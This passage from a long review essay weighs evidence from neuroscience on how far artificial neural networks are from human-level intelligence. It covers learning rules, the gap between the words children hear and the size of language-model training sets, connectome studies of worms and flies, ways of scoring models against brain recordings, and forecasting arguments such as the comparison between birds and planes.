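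It is also possible that the brain's learning rule is worse than backpropagation. Brain cells have to work with local signals and slow connections, while a computer can send an exact error to every weight. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation, has suggested that it may be more efficient than whatever the brain does. In that case, knowing the brain's rule would give no reason to expect that artificial networks will take a long time to match brains.

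The details of backpropagation may matter less than whether the brain follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes reduce the error fastest. Backpropagation is one way to calculate that direction, and the songbird's trial and error is another. Evidence that learning reduces errors doesn't settle whether the brain follows the gradient, because many other directions also reduce the error, some far more slowly. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* notes that successful learning reduces error by definition, and that how brains assign credit to the right neurons is still unknown.

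The recordings from mice make it more likely that the cortex uses neuron-specific errors, and so somewhat more likely that artificial networks aren't missing a radically different learning rule. They aren't enough to support the forecast on their own, because two networks with the same learning rule can differ greatly in their wiring, goals and the data they receive, and any of these could account for a difference in ability.

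### Words heard and words read

People learn language from far fewer words than machines do, which is the main reason to suspect that artificial networks are missing something. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, compared estimates of how much language people encounter with the sizes of two language models' training sets. The figures for models count tokens, which include punctuation and parts of words, but the difference between token and word counts is small compared with the gap between people and models.

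| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old, low estimate | 6 million |
| Five-year-old, high estimate | 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who reads regularly, high estimate | 400 million |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion |

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that children encounter 2 to 7 million words per year, or 10 to 35 million by age five, which is between Frank's two estimates. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, put modern training sets at 1 to 10 trillion words. At 10 trillion, a model trains on 25,000 times as many words as the well-read adult has encountered, and over a million times as many as the five-year-old at the low end.

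Feng and colleagues also tested what models learn from the amount of language a child hears. They used transcripts of home recordings from 20 English-speaking families, containing about 2.8 million tokens. One small model trained on all the transcripts chose the grammatical sentence in a pair 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a test of everyday world knowledge, it scored 50.1 per cent, no better than chance.

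This is a harsh test, since a child would hear 2.8 million words in only five to 17 months at the BabyLM rates. Models trained on larger amounts of simple dialogue written by GPT-4 improved more on word meaning and world knowledge as the data grew. GPT-4 had learned from a vast amount of text, so its dialogues may pass on some of the benefit of that training.

### What the word count leaves out

Children don't start from random weights. Frank's first possible explanation of the gap is that evolution gave infants some knowledge of objects and people, or brain wiring that makes such knowledge easy to acquire. If so, a fair comparison would set a model's training against both evolution and childhood.

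The size of the genome limits how much evolution can have contributed. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each with four possibilities, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. That is one bit for every 16,000 synapses, far too little to specify the strength of each one. A language model's training text of ten trillion words, at six bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, or about 77,000 times as much as the genome. Evolution therefore can't have passed down the equivalent of that text.

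The genome is still large compared with what a child hears. Sixty million words take up 360 megabytes, less than half of what the genome can hold. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, and people share most of it with chimpanzees, which don't learn to talk. But a few megabytes could describe a learning rule, a plan for connecting brain areas and a tendency to attend to voices. Short instructions can specify a large structure when the same pattern repeats, as in convolutional networks, which reuse their weights.

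If people learn efficiently because of something in the genome, engineers could write that ingredient in a modest amount of code. But it may still be hard to find, and evolution acted on nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years.

Children also receive much more than words. If each of the roughly two million fibres in the two optic nerves carries ten bits per second, a child awake for 12 hours a day takes in about 160 terabytes through the eyes by age four, more than the text in the largest training sets. Most of this is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child* (2024) describes a New York University model trained on more than 60 hours of video from one child's head camera, with about a quarter of a million spoken words. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, concluded that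 learning alone can achieve more than people commonly think. Vision can't explain the whole gap, though, because children born blind also learn to speak.

Frank's other explanation is that adults talk with children, simplify their speech and respond to what the child does, whereas a model in its main training only predicts text that others have written. The benefit doesn't seem to come from the words alone, since Feng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that speech addressed to children may be less useful for training language models than a mixture of sources.

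The comparison also equates very different achievements. A five-year-old can hold a conversation and learn a new game, but doesn't know the law of several countries or a dozen programming languages. Frank notes that researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models difficult ones. Part of the gap exists because models know much more, but Frank expects some of it to persist under fairer tests, since adults who pass most of the models' tests have seen far less text.

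### Learning within a prompt and after training

A trained language model can learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Its weights don't change, but its activations do, and the examples affect everything it writes afterwards. Frank compares this with a child learning the rules of a board game. If only the examples in the prompt are counted, a model can need as few as a person, although it acquires this ability only after training on an enormous amount of text. Developers need to train the model only once and can then copy its weights to any number of machines, which can't be done with a brain.

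A model loses what it learns from a prompt when the prompt is gone, unless the system saves it. A prompt of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, about as many as a child hears in six weeks to four and a half months. Many AI products store notes and insert them into later prompts. Such notes help with facts and instructions, but a skill that takes years of practice may be hard to write down.

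Changing the weights after each experience is harder, because new learning can erase old learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a unit with two inputs and no constant term should output 1 when both inputs are 1. Starting from zero, training gives each weight a value of 0.5. The unit then has to learn to output 0 when only the first input is on. Training on that case alone reduces the first weight to 0, so the output for the original case falls from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would handle both cases, and training on the two together finds them. Developers usually avoid catastrophic forgetting by mixing old and new data in large, occasional training runs and keeping the weights fixed in between.

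Continual learning, the steady addition of knowledge and skills without losing old ones, is therefore still a clear difference between brains and the standard way of running language models. Brains may manage it partly by learning at two speeds. O'Reilly describes a form of plasticity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in which a synapse stays ready to change for several seconds and a single event can have a rapid but often temporary effect. The cortex changes more slowly. A language model's prompt and weights are a similar pair, but most current systems have no routine way of moving what they learn from the prompt into the weights. Engineers widely recognise the need for such a transfer, and it may not require a new learning rule. Sutskever's view that people are still better learners than models is easiest to defend on this point.

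### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no practical method could learn human-like behaviour from data, in which case better learning rules would not help. It concludes that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

Their theorem concerns a learner that can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour. It must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that meets this condition with a reasonable probability:

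Pr(the program's behaviour is acceptable) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set that would be acceptable in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε may be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 possible replies are acceptable, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and a program that succeeds 2 per cent of the time beats it by a wide enough margin. According to the theorem, even this modest goal is intractable.

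The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, which is to decide from examples of inputs and yes-or-no outputs whether a short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A learner of the kind in the theorem would solve this problem, because we could run it on the examples and test the program it produces on new ones. If that program beats chance, a perfect one exists. Since the problem is hard, no efficient learner of this kind can exist.

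Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the hardness to a 2022 paper by Shuichi Hirahara on the NP-hardness of learning programs. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method, possibly one that uses random choices, for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and P versus NP remains open.

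In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the proof was machine-checked, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. NP-hardness results still hold. A method that took 2^√n steps for n variables would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would still need 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. The refutation weakens any claim that learning must take exponential time, but not the claim that it can't be done in polynomial time.

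Guerzhoy objects to a different assumption. The theorem is supposed to be about human behaviour, but the proof requires a learner that works on any examples a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is much more orderly than those examples need to be. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A learner could succeed on human data and fail on the artificial examples in the proof, so the difficulty of learning from those examples doesn't show that learning from human data is hard.

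To show that the argument has gone wrong, Guerzhoy applies the same proof to recognising photographs. The mathematics does not depend on the examples being human behaviour, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify images in the ImageNet collection is intractable, yet networks have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

A defender might reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results look random, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited memory and usually work through long algorithms on paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include these written steps. No learner could succeed if the data left out something essential, such as the secret key used to encrypt a message, but that failure would show little about human intelligence.

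These objections show that the proof fails as a statement about human-like AI. They don't show that such AI is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that they do. A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and allow for learners whose design suits the data. Children, for example, learn human behaviour from limited experience, using brains that evolution shaped for the task, and nobody expects them to learn equally well from arbitrary examples.

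## How much is known of how brains compute

Critics object that nobody can measure how far artificial neural networks still are from brains without knowing what brains compute. Neuroscientists know a great deal about brains, so the strength of this objection depends on what kind of knowledge is missing.

### Three levels of understanding

In the book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can understand a system that processes information. A cash register adding 47 and 38 illustrates them:

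- **The problem:** The register works out what the customer owes. Addition is the right operation because, among other things, the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items.
- **The procedure:** One register adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1. Another holds both numbers in binary and carries whenever a column reaches 2.
- **The parts:** Toothed wheels can carry out the steps, and so can transistors.

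An answer at one level does not provide the answers at the others. Someone can work out that the register adds by looking only at the keys and the display, but not how it adds. They may not realise that it adds at all if they see only the wheels. Timing gives some evidence about the procedure. A register that counted up one step at a time would take ten times as long to add 380 as to add 38, while one that worked column by column would need only one more column.

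Studies that copy single neurons address the parts and tests of performance address the problem, but critics say the main gap is the procedure. Neuroscientists have proposed answers at all three levels for a few circuits. In the songbird region described earlier, the problem is to learn a song, the proposed procedure is trial and error guided by dopamine, and the parts include the spines that receive the timing signals. It is much less clear whether the field's methods can produce such an account for a whole brain.

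### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Researchers can test those methods on a machine whose procedure engineers already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and other early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, so every transistor could be simulated. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

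Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the right circuits, such as an adder. It then stores the result in a register, a small internal memory, and moves on to the next instruction. A successful analysis would have uncovered some of this process.

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a chip in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped just one, and 1,565 made no difference. The 186 belong to general-purpose circuits that one game happened to need while starting up, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

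Recordings were also misleading. Some transistors switched more often when the latest point on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. But the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the computation. Another method tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where results collect, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall.

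The methods did find some real features of the chip. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, two of the patterns followed the clock that synchronizes the chip, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But the results did not reveal the cycle in which the chip reads, decodes and carries out instructions.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains and processors differ greatly and that people should be careful about generalising from one to the other. But several of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It behaves the same way every time, and the experimenters could record and alter any part of it.

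A better reply is that good neuroscientists design tasks that isolate one ability, whereas a video game uses most of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, but add that it is extremely difficult to find a task that uses only one of a brain's abilities. Good experiments also start from a theory. Someone who suspects that a chip contains adders, for example, can look for them. The songbird study and the experiment in which mice controlled a screen both tested specific predictions.

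The study is therefore stronger evidence against collecting data in the hope that an explanation will emerge than against neuroscience as a whole. It supports the critics insofar as bigger datasets alone won't reveal the brain's procedures. Researchers can likewise read every weight and activation in an artificial network, yet Jonas and Kording described the more complex networks of the time as "completely opaque".

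### The worm's wiring and its signals

Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip perfectly because they had its complete wiring diagram and knew how each transistor responds to its inputs. Biologists have had a wiring diagram, or connectome, for the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and their connections are largely the same from one animal to the next. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) mentions that the first diagram had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly.

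The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that models based on the worm's wiring diagram bore little resemblance to the activity of living worms, though many researchers had hailed the diagram as a blueprint for the flow of signals. In 2021, a colour-coded map of the worm's cell types let researchers match each recorded neuron to its place in the diagram, and they found no correlation between wiring and activity.

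When two neurons' activity rises and falls together, that is weak evidence that one influences the other, so Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured influence directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded over the next 30 seconds. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity, either directly or through cells in between.

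Neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to influence each other than neurons further apart in the wiring diagram, but many joined pairs showed no influence. Randi and colleagues also built a simulation from the diagram, using synapse counts as connection strengths. Its predictions matched the measured responses less closely than predicting the same average response for every pair would have.

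One reason is that a diagram doesn't show how strong a connection is and doesn't always show whether it excites or inhibits. The worm neuron AFD, for example, has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY by releasing a neuropeptide. When Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs of the simulated connections to the measurements, agreement improved but remained poor.

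Another reason is that some signals don't travel along the wiring. The neuron RID has only a few, weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through such chemicals, some in less than a second. Neuropeptides can therefore act almost as quickly as ordinary synaptic signals, at least in an animal small enough for them to reach their targets by diffusion.

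These results are limited because Randi and colleagues immobilised the worms, which were already sluggish from the genetic changes needed for the experiment. The simulation also relied on assumptions about how neurons respond, any of which could be wrong.

Later work by the same team suggests that some of them were. The Transmitter describes a model that the team trained on part of the measurements and tested on the rest. The model could send signals only along connections in the diagram, but it used indirect routes to predict responses even between neurons with no synapse joining them. It did poorly when the diagram was scrambled or when no diagram constrained it. Andrew Leifer, who leads the team, told the magazine that "most signaling is happening along the wires."

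Good predictions therefore require both the worm's diagram and measurements of activity. Even good predictions don't explain how the worm's nervous system computes. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, pointed out that the causes are represented in the model but unknown to researchers, which puts the worm in much the same position as an artificial network. Four decades after the first diagram, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, still call even the simple brains that biologists study most a "black box".

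### A fly brain simulated from its wiring

The results for the fruit fly are more encouraging. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain using its connectome. All were leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the simple model described earlier, with the same threshold and time constants. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and each neuron excited or inhibited others depending on which transmitter it was predicted to release. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse on the voltage, and took the rest from earlier work.

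Activating the simulated neurons that taste sugar sent a signal to a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. This happened in every run with the true connection strengths but in only one of 100 runs with the strengths shuffled, so the result depended on the details of the wiring.

They also tested the simulation against living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The simulation had predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of them produced it, as did four of the other 95. The simulation was therefore right about 101 types, or 95 per cent. A rule that always predicted no movement would have been right about 87 per cent, because most types don't move the proboscis. The 11 predictions of movement are better evidence, because 11 types picked at random would have included only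 one or two that move it.

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions, of which 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment. Some predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt, but the simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the fly tasted strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

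The simulation also suggested how one circuit works. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Based on these counts, both groups should activate it, but the simulation predicted a strong response only to the first, and recordings from flies showed the same result. In the simulation, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons, which suppress the grooming neuron. When Shiu and colleagues silenced those three, the second group activated the grooming neuron.

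In real flies, activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, perhaps because it suppresses another inhibitory neuron that normally holds the response back. The simulation could not reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting them has no effect. It also omits neuromodulators, electrical junctions and the shapes of neurons. Although the simulation covers almost the whole brain, it was tested only on feeding and grooming, simple responses that don't depend much on what the fly has learned.

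Researchers have also used wiring diagrams to identify procedures without a simulation. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two groups of visual neurons that respond to objects about the size of another fly. Each group excites inhibitory cells that suppress the other group, so the circuit works as a switch in which the more active group tends to silence the less active one. The diagram also showed that neurons involved in aggression connect to the circuit at this point, which suggested that a fly's mood could set the switch. When researchers used light to make flies aggressive, they found that the behaviour depended on the switch. This work explains the procedure, though only for one small circuit.

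### Same wiring, different activity

The difficulties with the worm reflect a general problem. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran presented a theory, developed with Ashok Litwin-Kumar, of what a connectome can and can't determine. It compares a "teacher" network, representing the real brain, with a "student" network trained to reproduce the teacher's activity. The two have identical connections, but their neurons and synapses may have different properties. Beiran found that identical connections are often not enough to make the networks behave alike.

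Circuits with the same wiring diagram can behave differently. Suppose the diagram is a single loop, a neuron that excites itself, and the neuron's activity at each step is its previous activity multiplied by a gain, which depends on the properties of the cell. If the activity starts at 1, a gain of 0.9 reduces it to 0.35 after ten steps, so the neuron gradually loses its input. A gain of 1 keeps the activity at 1, so the neuron retains its input. A gain of 1.1 raises the activity to 2.6 after ten steps, and it keeps growing.

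Two successive measurements of this neuron's activity would reveal its gain. In a larger network, each neuron's activity also depends on other neurons, so recording some of them gives information about the rest. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026), theoretical work has shown that recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to determine which of its possible activity patterns a network has.

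Another way to fill in the missing properties is to assume that the circuit is good at some task. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, gave an artificial network the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. The trained network then predicted how individual neurons in real flies respond. In Marr's terms, they used knowledge of the problem to work out details of the parts. This is easier for motion detection than for most of what a human brain does, because few other abilities are so clearly defined.

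### Brain emulation in 2026

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way to build human-level AI without understanding the brain's procedures. If a computer copies the brain's parts and their connections accurately enough, it should reproduce the brain's behaviour. The fly simulation is a rough step towards this.

Kyllmann and Keesey list complete connectomes for several species of worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, including flies of both sexes, but only partial ones for mice and people. The first complete fly connectomes took about a decade, and a mouse has roughly 700 times as many neurons as a fly, while a person has about 850,000 times as many. Faster microscopes and better image-recognition software are reducing the cost, but nobody yet has the wiring diagram needed to emulate a person.

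A complete wiring diagram would still show only one brain at one moment. Kyllmann and Keesey point out that it lacks synapse strengths, the brain's chemical state and the changes that come with learning. Someone emulating a human brain would have to measure these or infer them from recordings. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes datasets of this kind, the largest of which combines wiring, position and activity for nearly 12,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse.

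It is also unclear how much detail a copy needs. Papo and Buldú (2025), in *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience*, review features that network models of the brain usually leave out, such as glia and delays along fibres, and conclude that the right level of detail is still unknown. Identical simple neurons were enough to predict how a fly starts to feed, but the fly results don't show whether they would be enough for an ability that depends on years of learning.

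On present evidence, emulating a human brain is therefore a long way off, which supports Ng's warning about that route. This has little bearing on how soon other kinds of AI will reach human level, because they don't need the diagram.

### Scoring networks by how well they predict brain activity

Another approach is to take artificial networks that already perform a task and examine whether brains do it in the same way. Researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal, and record the network's activations and the brain's responses. For each recorded site in the brain, they then look for a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the response.

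Suppose the network has two units, A and B, and a site in the brain responds with 2 when only A is on, 1 when only B is on, and 3 when both are on. The best prediction is 2 × A + 1 × B. The researchers keep these weights and test them on new stimuli, since a weighted sum of many units can fit old data by chance. For four new stimuli, the activations of A and B and the site's response might be:

| A | B | Predicted response | Actual response |
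|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.6. Even a perfect model could not reach 1, because the brain's response to the same stimulus varies. Researchers repeat stimuli to estimate the highest correlation any model could achieve, called the noise ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.75, the network's score is 0.6/0.75, or 80 per cent. Some researchers square both correlations first, which gives 64 per cent for the same data, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

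A high score shows that the network's activations contain the information needed to predict the brain's responses, but not that the network and the brain use the same procedure. The two cash registers illustrate the difference. The binary register stores 13 as 1101, which means 8 + 4 + 0 + 1. If an experimenter records a signal in the decimal register that is proportional to the running total, a sum of the binary digits weighted by 8, 4, 2 and 1 predicts it with a score of 100 per cent, even though the registers store numbers differently and carry at different times.

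A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If no weighted sum of a network's activations predicts a brain area's responses, the network lacks something the area represents, or represents it in a form a weighted sum can't extract. The method can therefore rule out some models, but it can't confirm that the remaining ones work as the brain does.

### Networks trained to navigate

An animal's brain can track the animal's position from its speed and direction, an ability called path integration. Rats and other mammals have grid cells, each of which fires whenever the animal reaches one of a set of points that form a triangular grid across the floor. Several groups have reported that artificial networks trained on path integration developed units like grid cells. These results seemed to show that grid cells are for path integration and that training had found the brain's solution.

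Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track a position in a simulated square. Nearly 90 per cent learned the task, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), but only about 10 per cent of those had anything like grid cells. The count was generous, because a network needed only one grid-like unit to qualify. The search also concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells before.

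Whether the networks developed grid cells depended on how they had to report their position. Networks that gave two coordinates, or a distance and an angle, did not develop them. Grid cells appeared only when the output units imitated place cells, neurons that fire at particular locations, and only if each unit's activity peaked at one location and was suppressed in a ring around it. Real place cells lack this ring, and they often fire in several places and over areas of different sizes. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units these more realistic properties, the networks still learned to navigate but no longer developed grid cells.

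The grids also differed from real ones. A brain has several groups of grid cells, and the spacing in each group is roughly 1.4 times that of the next smaller one. Almost every artificial network had a single spacing, which depended on the width the researchers chose for the output profile. A follow-up paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

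Yet networks of this kind had earned nearly perfect matching scores in an earlier study, predicting activity in the relevant part of a mouse's brain almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that a network scores higher when its units respond in many independent ways, because the weighted sum then has more patterns to combine and can match more of the brain's responses, whether or not the network works like a brain. They retrained five types of network and found that those with more varied activity had higher published scores. They warned that this correlation was not strong evidence, but two other groups reported similar results for vision in monkeys and hearing in people.

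The same problem affects comparisons between language models and brain recordings from people who are reading or listening. Scores may rise with model size because larger models are more brain-like, or only because their activity contains more patterns that can be combined to match the recordings. If scores fall as models become more capable, the models may no longer use a procedure they shared with people, or they may have added knowledge that a reader's brain doesn't use during the experiment. A fairer comparison would equalise the variety of the models' activity before ranking them. Until researchers do that, neither trend would be good evidence about whether AI is approaching the brain's way of processing language.

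Schaeffer and colleagues still expect brains and networks to share some representations, because the task requires them. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs, for example, has to represent round red objects somehow. But the task doesn't determine how that information is spread across individual cells, and their results show that it need not produce any particular type of cell.

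Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, told the McGovern Institute that networks are more useful for predicting something new about the brain than for reproducing what researchers already know. Older models of grid cells, which theorists designed by hand, made such a prediction. In these models, each cell excites some cells and inhibits others in a fixed pattern, which produces regularly spaced bumps of activity. Signals about the animal's speed and direction move these bumps. Because the connections don't change, the models predicted that two grid cells that tend to fire together in one room would also do so in other rooms and during sleep. Recordings from animals later confirmed this.

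## Whether a builder needs to understand the brain

Neuroscientists can explain the procedures of only a few small circuits. Some people treat this as a reason to think that human-level AI is far off. Their argument has three premises:

1. Brains have features that nobody understands.
2. Some of those features may be necessary for human intelligence.
3. Artificial networks lack them.

The conclusion that machines may be far from human level rests on reasonable premises, but it is only a possibility. Since we don't know how brains compute, it is also possible that the brain's features are unnecessary or easy to replace, and that machines are close to human level.

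The mystery supports a long timeline only if it is more likely when human-level AI is hard to build than when it is easy. Suppose someone gives the two possibilities even odds and is certain that brains would look this mysterious if AI were hard. If brains would also look this mysterious 95 per cent of the time when AI is easy, the mystery raises the probability that AI is hard from 50 to only 51 per cent. If they would look this mysterious 25 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 80 per cent. The dispute is largely about how mysterious brains would look if AI were easy.

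### What the critics think is missing

The best defences of the argument name the features that machines lack. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, called for more research that uses findings about brains to improve AI. They argued that abstract thought depends on much older skills of perception and movement, which animals have and machines lack. On this view, matching animals is most of the work towards human-level AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test" for each species. An artificial beaver would pass if observers couldn't tell its dam-building from a real beaver's.

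AI has not progressed in that order. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, acknowledge that language models write working code and solve open problems in mathematics, while no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Abstract work therefore seems to depend less on animal skills than the earlier paper suggested. A defender could reply that language models benefit from those skills indirectly, by learning from text written by people who have bodies. This indirect benefit would be smaller for skills that nobody has written down.

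The 2026 paper describes three gaps: machines handle the physical world badly, stop learning after training, and use too much energy and data. For each gap, it proposes principles from neuroscience. One example comes from the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head moves. The reflex takes about 10 milliseconds, but new glasses make it inaccurate. The cerebellum detects the error, corrects it over hours or days, and passes the correction to a faster circuit. A robot could combine slow learning and fast action in the same way.

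Such examples show that biology has good solutions, but not that they are the only ones. Zador and colleagues think the gaps are unlikely to close through scaling alone, though they also write that scaling "may well continue to produce gains". They present their programme as preparation for when current methods stop improving, "in three years or in fifteen". This is a good reason to fund the research, but weak evidence about how far away human-level AI is.

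Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, took a more radical position in *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape* (2023). Engineers design chips so that microscopic fluctuations can't change a 0 into a 1. Brains have no such protection, so a tiny disturbance might grow until it alters behaviour. Heninger concluded that an ordinary computer probably can't emulate a brain, and that building AI able to outdo people at everything would be "extraordinarily difficult or impossible".

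A builder wants a system that works as well as a person, and such a system doesn't need to predict what a particular person will do. Similarly, a weather model can produce realistic storms without predicting the date of a storm next year. Growing disturbances do prevent exact prediction, since one that doubled every ten milliseconds would be a billion times larger after 0.3 seconds.

Steven Byrnes told Heninger that chaos might be a by-product of how brains work but could hardly explain how people invented quantum mechanics. Heninger replied that neurons might have an advantage at something intelligence requires, just as the parts of a quantum computer make it possible to factor large numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Byrnes thought this was coherent but implausible. He pointed out that people knew how to factor numbers slowly long before anyone built a quantum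 computer, whereas nobody has a method for human-level intelligence that lacks only faster hardware. This makes it more likely that we lack the right method than the right material, although Heninger thought we lack both.

### Birds and planes

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that brains would look just as mysterious even if AI were easy to build. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), he imagines that powerful AI requires only a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long. Evolution would still not have produced that design, because a brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times as long would increase the risk of being eaten before reproducing. Natural selection would favour a compact brain full of instincts and specialised circuits, refined over millions of generations. Much of the brain's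 complexity may also exist to make people want things that help them reproduce, rather than to make them intelligent.

Kokotajlo's main example is flight. Kokotajlo and an assistant collected data on historical engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. This happened even though, as a sceptic in the late 1800s could have pointed out, nobody knew how birds soar without flapping or how they steer. Planes flew without flapping and were far less energy efficient than birds.

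More engine power also made aircraft easier to design. With an engine a hundred times as powerful for its weight, even a crude craft with a few rotors could fly. Kokotajlo claims that more designs work when power is plentiful, though he notes that a stronger engine would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work. He expects larger networks and longer training to make AI design easier in the same way.

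Anyone who argues from a mysterious property of the brain that powerful AI is far off therefore has to show that AI needs the property, and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after their systems are large enough. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument about the brain's ability to learn from little data. A system that needed far more experience than a person to learn to manage a company would make many expensive mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it acquired them. If decades of research have not solved the problem, and larger networks reduce it only slowly, powerful AI could be a long way off. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument, though he doubts some of its premises. The same argument can be made about continual learning, the clearest difference between brains and language models. A machine that replaces an experienced employee probably needs it, so the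 main uncertainty is how long engineers will take to provide it.

### Whether intelligence resembles flight

Aviators had a clear measure of success, which was whether a machine stayed up under control. They also knew some of the physics, such as that lift grows in proportion to a wing's area and to the square of its speed. According to *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms*, the Wright brothers studied birds, helped to develop simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. Aviators could also measure power for a given weight in both engines and muscles.

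Intelligence has no agreed measure. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, describe the brain as "the only universally agreed-upon example" of intelligence. Their proposed test requires models of the brain to match it in internal activity as well as behaviour. An engineer can ignore internal activity and test whether a system does a particular job, but success at one job doesn't settle whether the system is intelligent in general.

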